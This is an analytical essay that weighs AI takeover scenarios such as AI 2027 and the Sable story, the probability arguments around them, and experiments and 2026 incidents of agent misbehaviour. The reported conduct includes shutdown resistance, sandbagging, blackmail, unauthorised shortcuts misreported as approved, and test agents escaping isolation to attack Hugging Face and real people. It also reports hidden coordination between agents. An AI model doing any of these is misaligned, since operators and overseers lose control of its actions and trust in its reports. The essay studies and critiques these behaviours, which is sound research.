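The mathematical models don't extend to takeover itself, so proponents who want to explain how one might happen usually describe a scenario, a sequence of imagined events that leads from the present to some outcome. A scenario can show that a path to that outcome exists. If a homeowner doubts that a burglar could get in, a friend can point to the drainpipe, the bathroom window that never shuts and the hour when the neighbours are at work. This explains how a burglary could happen, but not how likely one is.

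In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell five stories of human extinction because people in policy debates keep asking "But how?" They don't assign a probability to any of the stories. Coxon, who faced the same question after he resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (quoted in Gulf News, *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*).

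A story fails even as a demonstration if one of its steps is impossible or missing. Two takeover stories have reached a wide audience, and both mix steps that are supported by evidence with steps that their authors had to assume.

### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. In early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. A year later China steals Agent-2, which heightens the sense of an arms race. In March 2027 Agent-3 writes code better than any human programmer, yet 200,000 copies of it speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because other parts of the research limit the pace. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

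Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it treats OpenBrain's rules much as a greedy chief executive treats regulations. It quietly sabotages the alignment research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself, but it doesn't try to escape. Its monitors notice that it does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been trying to do badly. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press and Congress is furious, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

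In November OpenBrain begins using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power by giving excellent advice, lobbying skilfully and keeping alarming evidence from the committee. By December it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, many of whom talk to it for hours every day. AI systems later acquire a robot workforce, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the scenario's alternative ending, the committee chooses to slow down and people stay in control.

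The authors based their forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They describe everything after that, including the whole takeover, as much less grounded. In the story, the leap from good research engineer to superintelligence takes about a year, but they think it could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. They call their account of the models' aims "best-guess speculation" and compare predicting how a superhuman system would behave to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

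Some of the scenario's assumptions matter more than its dates. From Agent-3 onwards, the models think in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The authors knew of no leading company that had adopted this when they wrote. They acknowledge that if the models that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people could spot misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. The committee would also have little reason to take the risk if DeepCent were three years behind instead of two months.

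### Sable

The other story is the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In SuperSummary's account of the book, an AI company named Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model, Sable, which has a lasting memory, performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and does not reason in a human language. Galvanic takes some care but carries on despite warning signs. Sable copies itself out of the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI. It becomes superintelligent only towards the end, after which nobody can stop it.

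The authors made Sable weaker than they had to. In the book's online notes, under *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that a direct jump to superintelligence would have been "entirely plausible". They chose a slow and comprehensible path, which was better for persuading a sceptic because it has steps a sceptic can examine, such as a theft or a bribe. In another note, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they describe Galvanic's decision to continue despite the warning signs as, in a sense, the point of no return, so the story depends on a human decision as well as on the machine.

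Some of Sable's behaviour has a basis in experiments. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, which accompanies a video retelling of the story, lists studies in which models resisted shutdown, schemed against their developers or seemed to notice that they were being tested. But misbehaviour in a short test doesn't show that a model could keep a secret plan going for months across thousands of copies, so that part of the story is an assumption.

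Sable's special memory and its gains from running on many machines are also assumptions, though perhaps unnecessary ones. AI in Context dropped both from its video for simplicity, and argues in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. The book also includes no other AI as capable as Sable. Hanson's 2008 objection applies here, since rivals of similar ability might compete with Sable or expose it, though they might also join it.

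### Vividness and probability

Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls that story a work of fiction crafted to look like science. He thinks it uses narrative technique in place of forecasting. He points out that readers learn of Agent-3's powers partly through a briefing of the president and his advisers, which is good drama but doesn't explain how anyone built the system. He complains that Agent-2 arrives "by magic" and compares neuralese to the jargon of *Star Trek*. He also thinks it inexcusable for forecasters to ignore the field's long record of missed deadlines. In 2012, for example, people expected driverless cars to be everywhere by 2017.

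Marcus is too harsh about the missing mechanisms, because *AI 2027* describes real techniques. It explains neuralese in some detail, with a figure from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta. It also describes a training loop in which a model thinks about a problem for a long time and a new model learns to reach the same answer quickly, which is how DeepMind trained AlphaGo.

He makes a stronger point when he asks how well they would work outside mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof but not a prediction about a war between India and Pakistan, so a developer can't easily generate reliable training examples. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 the models have become good enough to judge such work, and the whole story depends on that assumption.

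The authors defend the detail by arguing that a vague story would be worse. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that people who avoid taking a stance are more likely to be right, but that a detailed story offers specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. The authors also write that the project would have lost much of its value if they had said only that a superior intelligence would find a way to win. They don't assume that an AI could talk anybody into anything, and have Agent-5 use ordinary lobbying instead. This answers the accusation of magical thinking rather well, but it doesn't show that the events are likely. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. These checks can expose an absurd step, but they can't show how often a real committee would vote to continue.

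Readers are bad at keeping plausibility and probability apart. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The forecasters who read about Poland gave the higher probability. They had to be wrong as a group, because every future that contains both events also contains the diplomatic break:

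$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\le P(A)$$

This mistake is the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail makes the story less probable, but it can make the story easier to believe by supplying a cause. For example, the theft of Agent-2 explains why OpenBrain feels unable to pause. This makes the takeover seem more credible, although a takeover that requires the theft is less probable than a takeover with or without the theft.

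Detail can make a sceptic's scenarios seem more probable too. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh orders five extinction scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise and argues that this also orders them from least to most probable. He could be right, because his vaguest scenario, in which a superintelligence uses a method that nobody can imagine, doesn't include the precise ones, so the rule that adding detail can't make a story more probable doesn't apply. But readers may find the later scenarios more likely only because they are easier to picture.

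Marcus mentions the conjunction fallacy and then turns it into a calculation. He supposes that the story needs eight critical developments, each with a 5% chance, and treats them as independent:

$$0.05^{8}\approx 0.00000000004$$

Marcus concludes that the probability is indistinguishable from zero. The result depends almost entirely on assuming that the eight developments are independent. If the first keeps its 5% but each of the other seven has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is about 0.04%, ten million times higher. Some of the 5% figures are also out of date. He was writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, and he expected agents that could help with AI research to remain little more than demonstrations for years. By 2026 METR was struggling to find programming tasks long enough to measure the best models.

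Even a correct calculation of this type would give the probability of only one exact future. *AI 2027* ends with a scene set in 2035, in which bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in offices and admire the AI's work. Marcus is surely right that this will not happen, but a takeover could happen without these creatures, so their improbability is not an argument against one.

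### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster who wants a probability for the outcome has to use broader steps than a story does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

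| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
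| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for doubt at each step. He thought tests would reveal many misaligned systems before anyone deployed them, and that smaller accidents would probably give people some warning. He also noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and very far from disempowering humanity. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%.

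The note gives only the new total, but modest changes to the figures in the table are enough to reach it. If a reader now considers the first two premises certain, the other four multiply to 9.9%. Someone who keeps the first and last figures but puts the middle four at 90%, 75%, 90% and 80% gets 30%. None of those figures is outlandish, so two people can disagree moderately at each step and reach totals that differ by a factor of six.

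Carlsmith's premises cover a loss of control that takes decades as well as a rapid one, so his result is not the probability of a rapid AI takeover. He also says that he put less emphasis than other writers on a sudden escalation of AI ability. On his original figures, the probability of a takeover by this route is 5.4% (fifth row), and a rapid takeover could account for only part of that.

Dividing the argument also helps people find evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with separate claims, for example that AI systems will know whether they are in training and that misaligned ones will seek power. Researchers can test some of these claims without knowing whether the whole argument succeeds.

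### How multiplication misleads

Long chains are very sensitive to small changes in their links.

| Probability of each step | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% |

Few people would claim to know whether a step in an argument about the future deserves 80% or 90%, but six steps at 80% give a combined probability of 26%, while six at 90% give 53%. The result can also depend on how finely a forecaster divides the argument. If she splits an 80% step in two, each half should get about 89%. If she splits all six steps this way but gives each half 80% because anything higher feels overconfident, the same argument gets 7% instead of 26%.

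Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses it as a danger for his own method. In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, roughly the result of multiplying six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, but Silver could have noticed a weakness in the method at the time. A candidate who survives the first five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

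A football cup shows how much this can matter. Imagine a new team that is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning each match, or weak, with a 20% chance. Before the tournament it has a 50% chance of winning any given match. Three wins in a row would therefore seem to have a probability of 12.5%. The correct figure is

$$\tfrac12\times0.8^3+\tfrac12\times0.2^3=26\%$$

Each win is evidence that the team is strong, so its chance of winning rises to 68% in the second match if it won the first, and to 76% in the third if it won the first two. A forecaster who uses 50% for every match counts her doubt about the team's strength three times.

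The steps towards a takeover similarly depend on some of the same uncertainties. If alignment proves very hard, developers are more likely to deploy misaligned systems and less likely to repair them. Carlsmith's 65% for his fourth premise applies to a world in which companies badly want these systems and safe ones are much harder to build. Readers who picture today's world when estimating this probability will give too low a number. The estimate requires them to imagine learning that the earlier premises had come true, which is harder than it sounds.

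The objection doesn't justify high estimates, because some events really do need many things to happen. Carlsmith points out that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how much it assumes. He tried to lessen the bias by restating his argument twice, once with fewer premises and once in terms of things going well. He also lowered his estimates because he thought very specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and because most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it.

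Multiplying the probabilities along one path also leaves out other paths to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if nobody had a strong incentive to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares put much more weight on this point. In *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, they write that their story "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because "many paths lead to the same destination". Similarly, a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing any of the moves in advance.

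Several routes do add probability, but how much they add depends on what they have in common. If there are five independent routes to a takeover and each has a 3% chance, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.97^5\approx14\%$$

Now suppose that all five routes require a capable and misaligned AI, which has a 10% chance of existing, and that each route then has a 30% chance of success. Each still has a 3% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now 10% × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 8%. Adding more stories about theft, blackmail or robots could never raise it above 10%, because they all require that AI to exist.

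A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion because champions have a long record of beating beginners. Superintelligence has no such record, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for the mismatch. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their book offers parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. The objection is fair if anyone treats the story as support for the claim in the book's title. To reach 95% confidence through six necessary steps, a forecaster would have to give each step more than 99%. Adding alternative endings cannot make up for a doubtful premise that they all depend on.

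### From software to physical control

In both stories, AI starts as software and has to gain control of the physical world. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the American research institute RAND Corporation, examines the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering (deliberately damaging the climate). According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers thought that AI was unlikely at present to do so on its own, but that it could cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

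According to Gulf News, RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not currently bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments made AI part of those decisions or if it got unauthorised access. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear plants but had to be carried in on a USB drive. Her example is reassuring about remote attacks, but it also shows that software can get past such a barrier if a person carries it.

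RAND considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. It found that AI could transform the design of pathogens, but in its scenario humans still oversaw and carried out the attack. In September 2026, a CNN article carried by Scripps News presented two views on whether an AI could manage such an attack without willing human attackers. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, answered that a design is only the beginning. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole structure collapse, and said that if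 it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

Larsen explained how a system without hands could get the work done, while Xing explained why the work would probably fail whoever did it. A persuasive AI doesn't remove the obstacle Xing described, because a deceived technician makes as many mistakes as any other. Xing also observed that instructions for chemical weapons are public, yet such weapons are rare, and he credited laws, police and controls on supplies. This is good evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence about an opponent that could plan around the controls and keep trying. Repeated attempts would, however, also give the authorities more chances to notice. Larsen's argument depends mostly on the AI being "much smarter", but he didn't say how much smarter or how many failures the plan could survive.

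Soares thought such details were irrelevant. He told CNN that he fears an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Xing called this sort of appeal "handwaving". Xing is right here, because "almost nothing" leaves out the details about factories, materials and months of work that anyone would need to judge the claim.

Extinction requires more than takeover. An AI system that killed everyone would have to run power stations and chip factories, and make repairs, without people, which is why *AI 2027* gives it a robot workforce first. Critch and Tsimerman assume, in their story of war between governments and robotics companies, that robots can do almost any human job by 2027. Robots had not come close to that by September 2026, when CNN reported that Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the Optimus robot.

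Critch and Tsimerman sort extinctions by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. These five categories cover every possible case by definition, which doesn't make any of them likely. In the stories about states, institutions and individuals, people use AI to kill one another, and no AI takes control. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and jobs until people can no longer afford food. An AI sets out to seize power only in the story where the AI intends to kill. It succeeds because a bribed and frightened employee hands over a copy of a more powerful system and a large minority of humanity then fights on its side.

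In *AI 2027*, the AI also gains power through human help. By December 2027, officials act on Agent-5's advice, so it needs no robots or viruses. Walsh objects that an AI would still need planning permission and would face protesters and lawsuits. This is a good objection to a machine that suddenly starts building paperclip factories across the countryside, but a weaker one when the AI's projects have the support of a government that believes it is winning a race. However, this control lasts only while people cooperate. Until machines can run and defend their own electricity supply, people who stop trusting the AI can still switch it off, and building enough machines to prevent that would take time even with government help.

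## Experiments and incidents: what AI systems have done

An AI system can hold on to power only if people cannot switch it off, and researchers have begun to test whether current systems stop when told to. They also test whether models lie to the people they work for or break rules to finish a task. Until July 2026, most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. That month, AI agents undergoing hacking tests at OpenAI and at a British government institute targeted real companies and people.

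### Early experiments and the chimpanzee comparison

Many early experiments put a language model in a fictional scenario. In one, the model ran a share portfolio for a struggling company, received an insider tip, and sometimes hid the tip when it reported to its manager. In another, a model blackmailed an employee after an email revealed the employee's affair. In a third experiment, which used almost no fiction, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command instead.

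Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on scheming and doubted that it had shown AI systems doing this. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They thought scheming was possible and worth taking seriously, but that the studies' methods were too loose to support strong claims either way.

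They compared the field to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers, some of whom raised the animals like children, wrote down the most impressive moments. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that a celebrated "sentence" of 16 signs was a repetitive plea for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published.

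Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which had no web access.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. When researchers had models play chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which is hard to explain away. But the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

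A sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. A model told to finish a task at all costs, and also to shut down, has conflicting instructions and will sometimes follow the first. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal, so it shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work. Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" for systems that can play any role on request, since playing a role convincingly does not show that a system would act that way outside it.

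Summerfield and colleagues anticipated several objections. One is that the danger is so great that researchers should accept weak evidence and act before it is too late. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not change how anyone interprets the evidence. They concede another objection, that the comparison with chimpanzees fails because models improve every few months.

They respond least well to the objection that scheming can be part of following instructions. They answer that a model that schemes only when instructed is much less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. That works for a developer who controls every instruction, but many agents also act on text from files, websites and other agents' messages.

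The maths experiment led to such a dispute. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues, who ran it, have since published their work on shutdown resistance in a journal. But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions and the exact wording of the prompt.

### Experiments with controls

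Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They gave ten models realistic computer tasks in which a shortcut would help. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money. The model could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the model could tamper with controls that were about to shut down a machine it needed.

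The researchers wrote eight versions of each of the seven tasks so they could change one condition at a time. Each model did every version three times, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. In nearly every case, they used software that checked the final state of the files and accounts to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. (Zero cases in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.)

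| Condition | Effect on how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Blocking the honest way to finish the task | up 15.7 percentage points, from 4 to 37 of 210 runs |
| Permitting the shortcut | up 6.2 points |
| Making the rule vague | up 4.8 points |
| Telling the agent that the task was critical | no change |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | down 7.6 points |

The agents' behaviour therefore depended on whether the shortcut was useful, as instrumental convergence predicts, and dramatic language had almost no effect. Most agents that took the shortcut had tried the official route first. Some then misdescribed what they had done, and one called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the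 honest route was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way to report the obstacle.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown itself on a much larger scale. They took 150 programming tasks and sessions, a third of them from real developers' work, and inserted a request to stop partway through the record of each one. They then recorded the model's next response. With seven models, six different requests and ten points of interruption, this made

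$$7\times150\times6\times10=63{,}000\text{ tests}$$

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The freely available model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

In these tests the model could check whether the request to stop really came from its operator. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tasks without that check, where Qwen's rate of failing to stop rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some of this apparent resistance may be sensible caution, because an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. But caution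 is unlikely to explain all of the resistance, because in 77% of the failures without the check, the model kept working without registering a refusal.

The check did not remove every failure either. On the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, asked to postpone one shutdown because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". This looks much milder than a rebellion, but it fits the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, since stopping would have left the task undone. In 18.5% of the failures on the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which is closer to a clerical error.

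The method would score an agent as fully compliant even if the agent had persuaded its operator never to send the request. It also covers only goals given in the prompt. A model that acquired its own goal in training might resist more.

Both experiments meet most of the demands that Summerfield and colleagues made, because they count every case, compare conditions and avoid lurid fiction. So does *SchemeArena* (2026), which varies one factor at a time and distinguishes whether an agent schemes voluntarily from whether it can scheme when guided. Rates from different studies are still hard to compare. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) collected 5,040 responses from seven models on software work and classed 57% of the responses to Chinese prompts and 59% of the responses to English prompts as active deception. That is more than ten times the rate at which agents took the shortcut in *Instrumental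 Choices*, but the two studies counted different things.

Counting deceptive answers also does not reveal what produces them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, though nothing in the machine favours deception. He suggests comparing false denials with false confessions. A model that denies trades it made, but does not confess to trades it never made, is lying in the direction that benefits it. In his experiments with two families of models, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without a deceptive mechanism, but also evidence that what the listener knows can influence a model's preference for a deceptive answer. He argues that even this does not show that the model devised the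 deception itself, because the strategy may come from its prompt or training data.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The test was not designed as an experiment on scheming. To solve each problem, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some were impossible.

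OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tried to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some still exchanged messages through a shared internal system, reached the internet and, between 10 and 12 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained limited private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Staff discovered the activity after an alert on 19 July. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

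Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents' main apparent motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They could already produce flags without solving the problems. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents did all this, according to OpenAI, "for no improvement on evaluation score". (Words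 such as "motive" are shorthand for a pattern in what the agents did and in the reasoning they wrote down, which may not be what actually produced their actions.)

The 198 unsolved problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another. This resembles the main result of *Instrumental Choices*, where agents broke rules mostly when they had no honest way to succeed.

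OpenAI also found a cause in training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded some of this cheating. The company believes the unauthorised messages grew out of other training that taught agents to work in teams. If so, the behaviour was a side effect of ordinary methods and arose without anyone writing a menacing story to elicit it. Proponents of the forecast expect misalignment to arise this way.

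The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. Others stopped working on their tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to everyone. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in a test that nobody had designed to detect it. But the group was far from unified, as agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

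Many of the agents also wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but said it might still lead to a solution. Another hesitated over the same problem until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one refused to take part. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted to know that agent's name so people could honour it.

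The same discussion includes a complaint about the restrictive terms OpenAI set for the investigators. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the report. METR also had to rely on AI tools, which it says are often unreliable, to sift more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it did not investigate the models' training. To establish causes, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and test the effect of removing parts of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

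### The UK institute's test runs

AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July and disclosed it in August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
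|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that this was the "first time we have seen risks around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting.

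The 43 runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, therefore overstates how much evidence there is and can't be treated as the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave in a new setting.

AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents went out of bounds even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't be certain when the agent recognised that its actions were real, and when it treated the people it contacted, including a real maintainer, as part of the exercise.

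### A bad test or a warning?

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, thinks the Hugging Face incident shows incompetence and negligence at OpenAI. In an interview with Mounk, he called it "a total failure of the test environment". He compared the company's decision to disable its safety controls to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens, though he thought disabling them was reasonable in a test. He also rejected the idea that a thousand agents had banded together, because they were one program running many times. He accepted that such products can do a lot of damage, but compared the prospect of human extinction by AI to that of aliens landing tomorrow.

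Kaplan is right that OpenAI's precautions were poor. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. However, weak isolation explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they attacked it. He is also partly wrong about the single program, since METR found that OpenAI had launched agents based on several models. Even if he were right, that would not be reassuring, because most takeover stories are about many copies of one program.

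Others found the incident much more alarming. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama says he has changed his view.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior", which suggests a wish that comes true in a way the wisher never wanted. The term fits both incidents well. The agents had orders to hack something, and they hacked the wrong things in order to succeed. They didn't need a desire for power to do this, and obeying the original order didn't make them safe.

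The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were a publicity stunt. This is hard to believe of the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. A publicity stunt also seems unlikely in the case of AISI, which has no model to sell and whose report mostly describes its own mistakes.

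If Kaplan's explanation is complete, the behaviour should disappear when agents have clear rules and tasks they can solve. It nearly did in *Instrumental Choices*, where it occurred in 4 of 210 runs, which supports his view that good test design matters. But some AISI agents went out of bounds even when a proper solution was available, which is evidence that bad task design is not the only cause.

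### How much this should change the forecast

The evidence is strongest for unintended behaviour, but in all of these cases the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, using means that people had forbidden or never considered. None of the studies or reports found an agent with a long-term aim of its own. Proponents of the forecast can answer that the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such an aim, because any sufficiently open-ended task would give an agent a reason to seek power. Sceptics can reply that an agent trying to pass a test has no use for power once the test is over.

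The attack on Hugging Face is also good evidence that agents can coordinate without permission. The AISI case, in which one agent left instructions for others, is weaker evidence of this. The agents in both incidents showed considerable ability, especially at finding unknown weaknesses in real systems, but the AISI agent failed when it had to persuade a suspicious human.

Neither incident came close to giving AI lasting control. AISI ended every run within about an hour of its alert, and OpenAI stopped its tests and locked away the research model. This is only partly reassuring, because people were slow to notice. OpenAI's alert came eleven days after the first message on the agents' main message board. OpenAI had also blocked an earlier route in the first week of July, but agents in new runs found another within days.

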